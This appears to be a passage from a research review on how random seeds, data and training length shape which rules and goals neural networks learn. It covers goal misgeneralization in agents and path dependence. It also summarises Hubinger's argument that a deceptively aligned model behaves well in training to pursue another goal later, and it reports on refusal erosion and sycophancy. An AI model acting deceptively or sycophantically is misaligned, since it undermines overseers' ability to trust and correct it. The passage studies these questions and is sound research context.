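In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained networks of several sizes, using 200 seeds per size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results had two peaks, with one group of seeds mostly succeeding and another mostly failing. The peaks remained under a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't create them.

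Two peaks first appeared at a minimum network size, three layers in one series of experiments. Above that size, the share of successful seeds rose gradually. Someone who trained only one network at each size could see a sudden jump in ability at almost any point in this range, depending on the random seeds.

Repeating such experiments with large language models would be very expensive, so the researchers approximated this by replacing the last attention layer and the output layer of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models with random weights. They then resumed training on mixtures of news text and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, using 80 different random replacements for each mixture. With 5% exam questions, most copies of the model with half a billion weights scored near 0% because they didn't give a valid answer. With 10%, the copies split into a group near 0% and a group at 25%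 or above. Guessing among the four options would give 25%. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 copies scored about 25% or higher.

The copies near 0% had failed to relearn how to answer a multiple-choice question, so they weren't following a rival rule. In Qin and colleagues' grammar experiment, by contrast, a network that scored 0% was consistently and competently following the linear rule. The addition results are harder to classify. A network that fails at 40 digits has learned some procedure that works up to 35, but if that procedure breaks down on longer numbers, the failure is closer to inability, like a mouse stuck against a wall, than to following a different rule, like a mouse that runs to the corner.

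When a network learns a skill can also be random. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied Pythia, the family of small language models that PolyPythias extends to ten seeds per size. In one test, the model is given the numbers from 1 to 9 followed by the numbers from 1 to 8, and has to predict another 9. The first checkpoint at which 9 became the model's most likely next word varied widely between seeds, and some seeds of the smaller models never learned to predict it. At 160 million and 410 million weights, all ten seeds learned to do so, and larger models learned earlier on average.

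When the skill did appear, it appeared abruptly. The cause was a change in attention, the part of a transformer that determines which earlier words affect each prediction. Some attention heads had been spreading their attention almost evenly, and within one interval between checkpoints they began to pick out the relevant earlier numbers. Baherwani and colleagues copied the later attention patterns into the checkpoint just before the jump, leaving its weights unchanged, and recovered most of the improvement. The earlier model could already do most of the rest of the task, so it had been held back by its failure to attend to the relevant numbers.

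Differences in when seeds learn a skill can easily be mistaken for differences in the rules they follow. If one seed learns a skill at step 20,000 and another at step 60,000, they will differ at step 40,000 but not at the end of training. Similarly, a run in the grammar experiment that scores 0% halfway through may reach 100% later. A difference at one checkpoint therefore can't show that either seed has settled on a rule. Researchers need to test the networks repeatedly and check that each one performs competently on the tests that distinguish the rules.

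### Whether scale removes the variation

Larger models acquire skills more reliably. With 10% exam questions, copies of the half-billion-weight version of Qwen2.5 split into two groups, while every copy of the 1.5-billion-weight version scored at or above roughly the guessing level. But Zhao, Qin and colleagues found the same split in the larger model when they gave it fewer exam questions, so luck still mattered at that size, but with scarcer data. Harder skills may produce the same split in even larger models.

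Larger models also become more alike in their predictions of ordinary text. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes. For each word in a sample of text, they measured how much two models' probabilities for the next word differed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. If one model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives each 0.5, the divergence from the first to the second is about 0.37.

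Training had four phases. Until about step 16, all the models gave nearly equal probabilities to every word. From step 16 to 256, they became more alike as they learned how common each word is. From step 256 to 2,000, they began to use context and diverged sharply, even though all of them were getting better at predicting text. After that, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smallest hardly did and ended about as far apart as they had started.

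In the larger models, much of the early divergence was temporary, which is evidence against the idea that early differences always last. The models came to agree on common words and on function words such as "the", but they continued to differ on nouns, verbs, adjectives and especially rare words. Internal structure can also be similar across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that four seeds of one small language model developed strikingly similar large-scale organisation, although only one of the four was examined closely.

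None of this tells us much about rules, since the 100 copies of BERT agreed on most MNLI pairs too.

Where researchers have tested rules directly, increasing network size hasn't reliably reduced the variation. Zhao, Qin and colleagues repeated the question-forming experiment with 80 seeds per setting, using repeated statements of which 90% favoured the hierarchical rule. Networks with three layers all scored around 70%, following neither rule consistently. With six layers, most seeds reached 100% and some fell to 0%. The larger networks could follow a rule consistently, but they didn't all learn the same one. Some seeds still learned the linear rule even when all the statements favoured the hierarchical one.

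Fine-tuning BERT gives another example, though it concerns overall accuracy. Jordan fine-tuned the base and large versions 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After allowing for the limited size of the test set, the estimated standard deviation between runs was 0.21 percentage points for the base version and 2.08 for the large one, so the large version had about 100 times the variance. RoBERTa gave the opposite result, but it differed from BERT in pretraining, not size.

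Li and colleagues remark that scale reduces random variation without eliminating it. That seems right for skills, but there is less reason to expect scale to reduce variation in which rule a network learns. A larger network can't find information in its training data that isn't there. If two rules fit all the data, scale can determine which one networks learn only by making one consistently easier to learn, and that may be the wrong one. Larger models also usually train on broader data, which is more likely to contain examples that distinguish the rules. In that case the reduced variation would come from the examples rather than from scale, and the seed would still determine the rule wherever such examples were missing.

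The direct evidence comes only from small models. The largest model in these comparisons had 1.5 billion weights, and the researchers randomised only part of it. The largest language model trained from scratch had 410 million. A developer that trains a frontier model only once can't tell from that run whether another seed would have produced a model that follows a different rule.

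## Which goal an agent learns when training cannot tell two goals apart

Tests of grammar show which rule a network applies to a sentence. To find out which goal an agent has learned, researchers can move the target and watch where the agent goes. The first experiments of this kind, published in 2022, gave little sign that the random seed affected the goal.

### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

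They found similar failures in two kinds of maze and in a game with keys and chests. In the game, the agent earned rewards only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key was a good strategy. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

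In all four tasks, the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, so it probably depends more on the data and the network's design than on chance. Langosco and colleagues suggest that a proxy can be easier to learn than the intended goal because it uses simpler features or more often gives the agent something to aim for.

CoinRun allowed more than two goals, however. The training method used an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward lies ahead. The critic's estimates were highest by the wall at the end of the level, and a coin made no discernible difference to them. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A single run had therefore produced two different proxies, since the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to assign high value to the wall.

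Including a few training levels that distinguished the two goals changed the agent's behavior. When the coin was in a random place in just 2% of training levels, the agent went for it far more reliably, and a larger share helped further. Changing the agent's behavior was harder in the cheese maze, where Langosco and colleagues varied the position of the cheese within a region around the corner. The agent kept relying on location until that region was quite large.

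Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried much smaller shares of distinguishing levels, from 0.001% upwards, in three simpler games. With ordinary training, agents still misgeneralized in the cheese-in-the-corner maze and in a version of keys and chests until about 10% of levels distinguished the goals. In the third game, where the cheese normally sat on a dish and the proxy goal was to reach the dish, about 1% was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

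These thresholds come from averages over seeds (eight for the cheese-in-the-corner maze). An average halfway between success and failure could mean that half the agents learned to pursue the cheese and half the corner, or that every agent pursued the cheese in some mazes and the corner in others. For the first of the eight seeds, the researchers mapped performance by the position of the cheese. The agent performed well for more cheese positions as the share of distinguishing levels rose, so the change was gradual in at least that seed.

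### Red, green and the yellow line

The preference for a yellow gem over a red line also seemed consistent until Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 agents to investigate it in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*. They first noticed that, in the original test, shrinking each picture to the 64 × 64 pixels the agent receives made the line vanish about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time. The agent may often have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

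The researchers therefore built small 5 × 5 mazes with clearly visible objects in pure colours. For each version of the task, they trained 100 agents that differed only in seed and tested each in the same 1,000 new mazes. A trained agent reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for one moving at random, so a loss of ability was easy to spot. Agents stepped on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of mazes as a full preference.

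Given a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and most remained capable either way. The seed seemed to have made some agents pursue shape and others colour.

The agents' apparent preference for shape seems to have come from which color channel they happened to rely on. An agent receives each picture as three grids of numbers, called channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so a yellow line appears in both of those channels, and an agent can learn to find it through either. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly detect a green line, so it goes for the yellow gem. One that relies on the green channel can detect both objects, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek think these were the agents that chose the green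 line.

To check this, they trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly between the two, although many had no strong preference and had probably learned to use both channels. Those that preferred the green line to the red one also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as the explanation predicts. Preference between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in preference between the gem and the red line.

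Here symmetry breaking does change what an agent pursues. On a black background, swapping the red and green channels would make almost no difference to training, but it would reverse an agent's choice between a red line and a green one. The patterned backgrounds of the earlier mazes favoured some colours over others. Ramanauskas and Şimşek believe this is why agents trained in those mazes were so much more consistent about the red line. The backgrounds broke the symmetry explicitly, so the seed had less influence on the agent's choice.

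This is a milder case than the mouse that runs past its cheese. Better perception might correct the agent's behaviour, so the seed changed which feature the agent used to find its target more than it changed the agent's goal.

The explanation also doesn't account for one result. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, where only one channel shows the line. These agents should have had no choice of channel, but when offered a yellow line and a red gem, they again split about evenly, and the researchers don't know why.

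The experiment also doesn't show when each agent settled on a channel. The researchers tested only finished agents and didn't train copies from checkpoints, so it could have happened at any time in the 10 million training steps. The seed set both the initial weights and the training mazes, and either could have determined which channel an agent settled on.

Of 512 agents trained to find a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If the true rate is 1 in 512, ten training runs would have only a 2% chance of including such an agent. The preference was strong over 1,000 mazes, so it is unlikely to be noise in the test, although searching through 22 measurements for every agent makes it likely that something unusual will turn up.

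Colour isn't always the stronger cue, either. When Brown and Young trained agents to reach coloured shapes, the agents' later choices depended more on shape than on colour. Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so the experiment can't show how often another seed would have given a different result. The result suggests that which feature an agent follows depends on the network and on how the objects appear to it, and there may be no general preference for colour or shape.

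### From the corner to the cheese

All of these tests were run at the end of training. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) followed agents throughout training and found that their goal changed.

They used a simplified cheese-in-the-corner game. It takes place on a 13 × 13 grid with walls around the edge, which leaves 11 × 11 open squares and nothing to block the way. The mouse can move up, down, left or right, and earns 1 for reaching the cheese before time runs out. The researchers varied two settings:

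- The mixing parameter, *α*, is the share of levels in which the cheese can be on any square. In the rest, it is in the top-left corner.
- The discount rate, *γ*, determines how much a reward loses by coming late. If *γ* is 0.98, cheese reached on the tenth move is worth 0.98⁹, or about 0.83.

The agent was a network with 15 convolutional layers, a design used for images. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a simple method that makes actions more likely if reward followed them. The mouse and the cheese can occupy only 14,520 pairs of squares, so the researchers could calculate the agent's exact regret, which is the average reward of the best possible policy minus that of the agent.

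For their most detailed measurements, they set *α* to 0.6 and *γ* to 0.98 and trained 25 agents with different seeds. They detected all three of the phases below in 23 of the runs. Regret stayed roughly level during each phase and fell quickly between phases, while the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), a measure of complexity, rose.

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
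|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is | 28 | 6 |
| 2b | Takes a shortest route to the corner, passing over the cheese if it lies on such a route | 126 | 47 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The researchers use the name 2a only for a version of corner-seeking that ignores the cheese. In a few runs, they also saw a stage in which the mouse took the best route only if the cheese was on one particular side of it.

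A mouse in phase 2b is already good at seeking the corner. It crosses the cheese's square only if the cheese is above it, to its left, or both, and not below it or to its right. The cheese is in one of these positions in 29% of levels if it can be on any square. Elliott and colleagues point out that stopping one of their runs at checkpoint 2,000 would have given them a misaligned agent, assuming the designer wanted it to find cheese. The same run later produced a mouse that went straight to the cheese.

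To see how much the settings mattered, the researchers trained 14 or 15 seeds at each of 12 combinations of *α* and *γ*. Agents reached phase 1 very early under every combination. The step at which they moved from phase 1 to phase 2b depended almost entirely on the settings, so the seed had little effect on it. A simple formula in *α* and *γ* predicted this step to within 9.1%. When *γ* was 0.99 and *α* was 0.6 or 0.7, the agents skipped phase 2b and went directly from phase 1 to seeking the cheese.

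These results count against early commitment to a goal. The mouse headed for the corner early in training, kept doing so for a long time, and then stopped. But in most of the training levels the cheese could be anywhere, so corner and cheese were not training-equivalent goals. When the cheese was in the corner of every training level, agents learned to seek only the corner. The experiment shows that an agent can abandon an early goal when the data count against it, but not that it would do so when the data fit both goals equally well. The grammar networks are better evidence on that point, since some of them abandoned the linear rule without seeing any question that contradicted it.

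### What the LLC measures

The LLC depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. As *ε* shrinks, the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the solution's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to *ε* to the power *λ*, where *λ* is the LLC.

With a single weight *w* and a loss of *w*², the region has a width of 2√*ε*, so *λ* is 1/2. A loss of *w*⁴ is flatter at the bottom, so the width is proportional to the fourth root of *ε*, and *λ* is 1/4. A weight that doesn't affect the loss adds nothing to *λ*. The mouse's network has many thousands of weights, but an LLC of 28 is what an ordinary bowl with about 57 directions would have.

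For a network of this size, Elliott and colleagues could only estimate the LLC. They started from a checkpoint, added random noise to the weights while a pull towards the starting point kept them nearby, and measured the average rise in regret. Their estimate is 1,000 times that rise, so an LLC of 28 means that regret rose by about 0.03 on average, and an LLC of 329 by about 0.33. Regret rose less for the corner-seeking policies than for the cheese-seeking ones, and in that sense the corner-seeking policies were simpler.

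Part of the difference might arise because a policy with low regret has more room to get worse. Elliott and colleagues tested whether the LLC was just a linear function of regret and found that it wasn't. They also found that the overall size of the weights grew steadily instead of following the same steps. Neither check excludes a more complicated relationship with regret, but the LLC and regret are clearly not the same quantity. During phase 3, the LLC drifted down while the policy hardly changed, which suggests that the network came to implement nearly the same policy in a simpler way.

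### Why a simpler goal can win for a while

Elliott and colleagues predicted the stages from singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to describe Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible settings of the weights rather than holding one current setting. As data arrive, it moves probability towards the settings that do well.

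The free energy, *F*, of a region of weight space shows how much probability the region holds, with a lower value meaning more. Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's formula for it to reinforcement learning. After *n* trajectories, each a single attempt at a level, the free energy is approximately

*F* = *nG* + *λ* log *n*,

where *G* is the regret of the solution at the centre of the region, *λ* is its LLC and log is the natural logarithm. The first term is a penalty for performing badly, and the second is a penalty for complexity. The penalty for bad performance grows faster, so a simple policy with some regret can be favoured at first and lose later.

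Take the mean LLCs from the experiment, and suppose for illustration that the corner-seeker has a regret of 0.05 and the cheese-seeker has none.

| Trajectories | *F* for the corner | *F* for the cheese | Favoured goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 920 | 2,273 | Corner |
| 43,000 | 3,494 | 3,510 | Almost a tie |
| 100,000 | 6,451 | 3,788 | Cheese |

The crossover, *n*\*, is where the two free energies are equal, which gives

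*n*\*/log *n*\* = *δλ*/*δG*,

where *δλ* is the difference in LLC and *δG* is the difference in regret. Here *δλ* is 329 − 126 = 203, so the ratio is 203/0.05 = 4,060, and *n*\* is about 43,000. The change is abrupt because probability depends exponentially on free energy. By 45,000 trajectories, the difference in *F* is about 75, which makes cheese-seeking more probable by a factor of *e*⁷⁵.

The training data affect the crossover through *δG*. On this grid, with *γ* at 0.98, a mouse in phase 2b would have a regret of about 0.05 if 8% of levels could have the cheese anywhere. At 60%, its regret would be about 0.37, and the crossover would come at about 4,600 trajectories. At 1%, the crossover would come at about 420,000. These figures assume that the LLCs stay the same and ignore the smaller terms in the formula, so they show only the direction of the effect, not when a real run will switch.

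If the cheese is always in the corner, *δG* is zero. The formula then favours whichever goal is simpler, and more data strengthens the preference. This could explain why agents trained only on corner levels consistently learn to seek the corner across seeds, but only if corner-seeking is simpler when measured on those levels alone. The evidence for that is weak. Elliott and colleagues estimated the LLC using only corner levels, on which both goals are optimal. The estimate often jumped or changed direction when a run switched from seeking the corner to seeking the cheese, but it varied much more within runs and between seeds than in the main measurements.

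### The gap between the theory and gradient descent

Elliott and colleagues proved their result for a Bayesian learner but trained their agents by gradient descent. They describe the relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent as an open problem and use the theory to generate predictions to test. The agents passed through stages of falling regret and rising LLC, as predicted, but that doesn't prove that the Bayesian trade-off caused the stages.

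The proof guarantees the formula at the best possible policies, provided that no trajectory can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting point. For a policy that isn't the best, such as corner-seeking when *α* is 0.6, the proof also requires a condition on the variance of the regret estimates, which has to be verified.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that gradient descent doesn't necessarily find the weights a Bayesian learner would consider most probable, although Bayesian theory has been a useful guide in experiments. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026) likewise states that there is little reason, in advance, to expect gradient methods to favour simpler solutions. It does derive a bias towards simpler solutions for Langevin dynamics, an idealised form of training with added random noise. But that result doesn't cover networks with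 functions that have a sharp corner, such as ReLU, which the mouse's network uses.

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, argue for a closer connection between gradient descent and Bayesian learning. In their model, gradient descent late in training spreads over nearby weights much as a Bayesian learner would, but only over those it can reach. The seed could therefore still affect where training ends up, because a Bayesian learner weighs every region at once, while a gradient descent run may never get from its starting point to a region that the formula favours.

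The seed should also matter where the formula gives a tie. On a black background, the yellow line is about as easy to find through the red channel as through the green one, and both earn the same reward. A Bayesian learner would split its probability about equally between the two, but a single agent often comes to rely mainly on one. Corner and cheese are much less evenly matched, which may be why different seeds so often give the same result there.

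### Seed, data and length of training

To find out why an agent learned a particular goal, researchers have to change the seed, the data or the length of training while keeping the other two fixed. In the grid world, changing the data had the largest effect. Agents learned to seek only the corner when *α* was 0. When *α* was 1, the cheese was no more likely to be in the corner than in any other square, and the agents never went through a corner-seeking phase.

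When the data distinguished the goals, the same run could produce an agent that sought the corner if training stopped early and one that sought the cheese if it continued. But training for longer doesn't reliably solve the problem. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents for substantially longer in the cheese-on-a-dish game, the share of levels that had to distinguish the goals fell only slightly.

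The seed had its clearest effect on the choice between colour channels. In the grid world, it sometimes affected the course of training more than the goal the agent learned. With *α* at 0.7 and *γ* at 0.98, some runs went through phase 2b and others skipped it, but in both cases the agent learned to pursue the cheese.

Agents trained from different seeds can also look, for a while, as if they had learned different goals when they only switch from corner to cheese at different times. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained their agents long enough for all to converge on the training task, which makes this explanation less likely for the colour-channel preferences. They didn't test whether those preferences would have lasted through further training.

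## Whether an early commitment survives later training

The agents that chose between colour channels trained on one task with one kind of reward. A language model goes through several kinds of training in turn, so an early commitment has to survive changes in both the data and the objective. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example answers, usually to instructions. Developers often follow this with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two answers more likely relative to the worse one, or with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. Any of these stages could preserve, change or erase an early commitment.

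### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) describe two extremes in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* and are mostly agnostic about which is closer to the truth. With high path dependence, the circuits a network learns early (parts that carry out particular computations) differ from run to run, shape what it learns next and survive to the end of training. A property measured halfway through training would still hold in the final network, even if that network became much more capable. With low path dependence, networks from different runs end up alike whatever order they learned things in, and new circuits often replace old ones.

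Early features could persist because they remove the error signal that rival features need, as *x* removes the signal for *y* in the two-feature example. Runs might also settle into different but equally stable ways of breaking down a task. But Hebbar and Hubinger point to grokking, in which a network switches late from memorising to solving new cases, as the modular addition network did. A transition like that could wipe out early circuits. Low-loss paths between apparently different solutions might also be so common that training can easily move from one solution to another.

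In one of their diagrams, a run learns feature C and another learns feature D. The two features exclude each other, so the runs look committed to different outcomes. Both runs then learn feature E, which destroys C and D. Anyone who stopped before E appeared would have wrongly concluded that training was strongly path-dependent.

The essay breaks path dependence into eight properties, four of which bear directly on whether a seed settles a goal:

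| Property | What it would mean for the mouse | Closest evidence from small networks |
|---|---|---|
| Variance across runs | Some seeds seek cheese and others the corner | Seeds differed in which colour channel they used, but mostly agreed on seeking the corner |
| Distinct clusters | Few mice fall between the two goals | Stable grammar runs finished at about 0% or 100% |
| Stability of clusters | A small nudge wears off, while a large one switches the goal for good | Some copies of BERT moved closer to the centre of their cluster, but the researchers didn't nudge them |
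| Predictive power of checkpoints | The goal halfway through is the final goal | Grammar runs all followed the linear rule at first and separated later |

The other four are sensitivity to small changes in the set-up, sensitivity to early interventions, the survival of circuits, and whether a fixed rule such as "the simplest solution wins" can predict the outcome without retracing training. Hebbar and Hubinger suspect that all eight vary together, but they leave open whether a single scale is enough. If it is, then when different seeds lead to different results, a run's state halfway through training should predict its final state well. The grammar networks don't fit this, because they behaved alike at first and still ended up with different rules.

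### Hubinger's argument about deception

Hubinger used the same distinction in a talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022). A deceptively aligned model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a different goal afterwards. During training it acts the same way as a model that shares its developers' aims, so the two have training-equivalent goals.

In the high-path-dependence version of the argument, the model first picks up rough proxies, such as going right in CoinRun. It also learns about the world, and eventually about its own training, until its understanding of what its trainers want is more accurate than its proxies. Gradient descent could use that understanding by perfecting the proxies, or by replacing them with the aim of doing whatever the trainers want. Hubinger argues that turning the proxies into long-term goals would improve performance just as much and require a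 much smaller change. A model that wants coins indefinitely and knows it is in training has a reason, for now, to do what its trainers want.

After that, the proxies have "crystallized". The model does equally well in training whether its goal is coins, stamps or paperclips, so the loss no longer produces a gradient that would change its goal. A proxy the model happened to pick up early would then become its final goal.

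This is the most direct argument that an accident of early training could fix a goal, but its last step is open to question. If the loss doesn't depend on the goal, training neither pushes the model away from that goal nor holds it there. For example, noise moved the multipliers *u* and *v* from one equally good pair to another. Hubinger makes an exception for updates from regularization, such as weight decay, and noise could be another.

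In the low-path-dependence version, training finds the simplest model that fits the data, whatever path it takes. Hubinger expects deception there too, because almost any long-term goal will lead a model to behave as training rewards. A deceptive model's goal can therefore be very simple, whereas an honest model has to represent a complicated goal correctly. Deception takes some extra computation, but Hubinger doesn't expect that to be enough to prevent it. On this view, path dependence affects which goal a deceptive model ends up with more than it affects whether the model is deceptive.

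Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence at the time, citing grokking and work that found gradient descent reaches particular solutions about as often as random sampling would. The evidence for high path dependence included the 100 copies of BERT. Both the high and low path dependence versions assume a model that fully understands what its trainers want, and Hubinger presents them as simplified stories.

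### The bet against path dependence

One reader of the essay offered to bet on "basically no path dependence" in most current designs, arguing that training results replicate well. Another reader disagreed, citing a small ReLU network that sorts points into two classes. Penalizing the size of the weights for only the first 100 steps or so led the network to draw a different boundary between the classes. That boundary lasted for at least 5,000 steps after the penalty was removed.

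The second reader added that almost every seed could lead to the same result even though a simple early nudge would produce a different one, which perhaps only one seed in a quadrillion would reach by chance. The reply was that both sides then agreed about the facts, but that this shouldn't count as path dependence, because the path makes no difference across the runs training would actually produce.

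Both definitions are reasonable. Only variation across ordinary runs is evidence about whether random symmetry breaking determines a network's goal, but sensitivity to a deliberate nudge helps show whether developers could choose that goal.

The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offered some evidence for low path dependence. Induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, form at around the same point in training across a range of model sizes and designs. But nearly every language model needs the skill they provide, and models could all acquire it at around the same point yet still use it differently. Another comment suggested that path dependence is low for loss and moderate to high for specific representations and behaviours, which fits the grammar networks and the copies of BERT well.

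Another commenter expected the path dependence that matters most for safety to come from a model's influence on its own training data. In reinforcement learning, the model's actions determine what it experiences, whereas a text predictor sees the same next word whatever it guessed. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner may rarely find out what happens when it reaches cheese somewhere else.

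### Whether more pretraining makes fine-tuning predictable

Robert Kirk commented that some training processes are probably path-dependent and others not, and Hubinger agreed. Kirk (2023), in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, then proposed a condition that might distinguish them. Fine-tuning runs of BERT often ended in separate basins, while runs of RoBERTa and T5, which had much longer pretraining, generally didn't. Kirk inferred that fine-tuning is path-dependent when pretraining stops far from convergence, the point at which more training would hardly improve the model.

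The largest language models of the time were trained on most of their pretraining text only once, and training stopped well short of convergence. Kirk therefore expected them to behave like BERT, which generalises differently depending on the fine-tuning seed. Kirk also expected longer pretraining to make one set of features clearly the most useful for a new task, so that every fine-tuning run would rely on it. If so, models trained on more text for their size, such as Chinchilla and LLaMA, should fine-tune more consistently than GPT-3.

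Kirk wrote the post in about two hours and labelled it speculation. Later evidence on fine-tuning stability doesn't show a simple trend, since longer pretraining sometimes left MultiBERT and OLMo less settled in one basin. The argument also relies on linear connectivity as a sign that runs work in the same way, but networks with no barrier between them can still use different features. Kirk also pointed out that fine-tuning might follow the same path every time without that path being a good one.

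### Critical learning periods

Some of the earliest evidence that the effects of early training can persist came from image classifiers. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, took their idea from animals, in which poor vision early in life can cause permanent damage. They blurred every training picture by shrinking it from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging it again. After some number of epochs, they removed the blur and trained the network for 160 more.

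Blurring the training pictures for more than the first 40 to 60 epochs made the final network much less accurate, with up to three times as many errors. Another test limited the blur to 40 epochs and varied when it began. The damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30 and small or absent when it began late in training.

Some early training conditions had no such lasting effect. A network that started with upside-down pictures or shuffled class labels soon recovered once the researchers corrected them. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less damage than blurring them. The researchers' explanation is that the network learns nothing about pictures from noise, but learns from blurred pictures that pictures contain no fine detail.

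*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) found the same early sensitivity in networks simple enough to analyse, with two competing pathways like the paths for *x* and *y*. Temporarily handicapping one pathway did the most damage early in training. The damage was greater in deeper networks, much as depth magnified a slight lead in the two-feature example.

The damage may not be as permanent as it first seemed. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blurring experiment with a network whose learning rate fell by 3% every epoch. After 140 epochs of blur, its training steps were only about 1.4% of their original size, which left little room to recover. When Pawlak reset the learning rate to its starting value as training switched to clear pictures, the gap in accuracy almost closed. When training started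 with only 1,000 clear pictures instead of blurred ones, the reset closed the gap completely.

The learning rate can't be the whole explanation, because Achille and colleagues had also found a critical period at a constant rate. The reset also worked less well when the deficit affected only some classes. The network then kept confusing those classes with others, even when its overall accuracy was high.

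These experiments concern perception, and a perceptual deficit is not a change in goal. Still, the contrast between blur and shuffled labels may be relevant to goals. Blur affects features that much of the network builds on, while shuffled labels mostly affect how the last layer uses those features. Later training could replace a goal fairly easily if the goal resembles the last layer's use of features more than the features themselves, but nobody has established that it does.

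### What a model reads first

In *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, Harwani and Zheng (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They call it primacy bias, the extent to which early data make later data harder to learn. They began with small image classifiers, which they trained on pictures with random labels and then mostly on correctly labelled pictures from another task. Narrow networks were less accurate than networks of the same width that had started on the second task. The difference was sharply smaller in wider networks and nearly zero in the widest.

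By the end of training, networks of every width did badly on the random labels they were first trained on. The first phase still affected the narrow networks' performance, even though they no longer showed what they had learned in it. The wider networks escaped this effect, possibly because they reused fewer of the neurons that had been most active in the first phase.

Harwani and Zheng then trained language models with 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion weights. Each model spent the first half of training on English, code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English. At every size, the models that started on something other than English finished with a higher loss on English text than a model that started on English.

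Part of this could be because the models that started with English saw about twice as much of it. Harwani and Zheng reply that each half of training was largely long enough for the models to converge. They also didn't reset the learning rate between the halves, so, as in the blurring experiments, the schedule may have made the early data harder to overcome. The three model sizes don't isolate the effect of size, because the researchers gave larger models more data. The billion-weight model therefore had no more spare capacity for its task than the smallest one.

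Mixing some English into both halves of training reduced the effect. This was done by replacing 30% of the training updates with batches from a sample of the later English data. In models with a billion weights, it lowered the final English loss for all four starting corpora. All of these results concern how well a model predicts text. A model trained on Finnish first could predict English slightly worse as a result and still pursue the same goals.

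### What a model reads last

Recent data can leave a hidden effect too. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made six copies of a partly trained OLMo-2 model with a billion weights. The model had seen about 49 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each copy then read 500 million more tokens of a single kind:

- ordinary web text;
- web text with a different quality filter;
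- writing about norms and how AI models should behave;
- safety text, with harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them;
- mathematical text;
- synthetic educational text.

All six then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusing harmful requests. Afterwards they scored within about one percentage point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, so a developer would have had no reason to prefer one to another.

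The researchers next gave every copy the same DPO training, on general preferences between answers. This made all of them refuse harmful requests less often. Averaged over three test sets, the refusal rate fell by 32 percentage points in the copy that had read web text last and by 24 points in the one that had read safety text last. Compared with the web copy, the other four had little or no protection from this drop. The gap between the web and safety copies also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task.

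To test whether the order mattered, they trained two more copies on the same safety text and filtered web text in opposite orders. The protection depended on the safety text coming last. It also faded as the final stretch became a smaller share of pretraining. For a model that had already seen 4 trillion tokens, 500 million is about 0.01%, and the effect was close to zero at shares around that size.

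So two models can behave alike and still respond differently to the same further training. This is path dependence, but recent training has more influence than early training. Each copy's training text was also chosen deliberately, so the experiment shows that the data leave a trace but doesn't test whether random differences between seeds do.

### Which answers a model gives up under pressure

Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, traced sycophancy through 741 checkpoints of 30 openly released models. Sycophancy is a tendency to give way to a user who offers an opinion or an objection but no new evidence. They presented 240 short moral scenarios, such as someone putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. They wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, so that every checkpoint started from the same answer. Then the user disagreed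 or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict.

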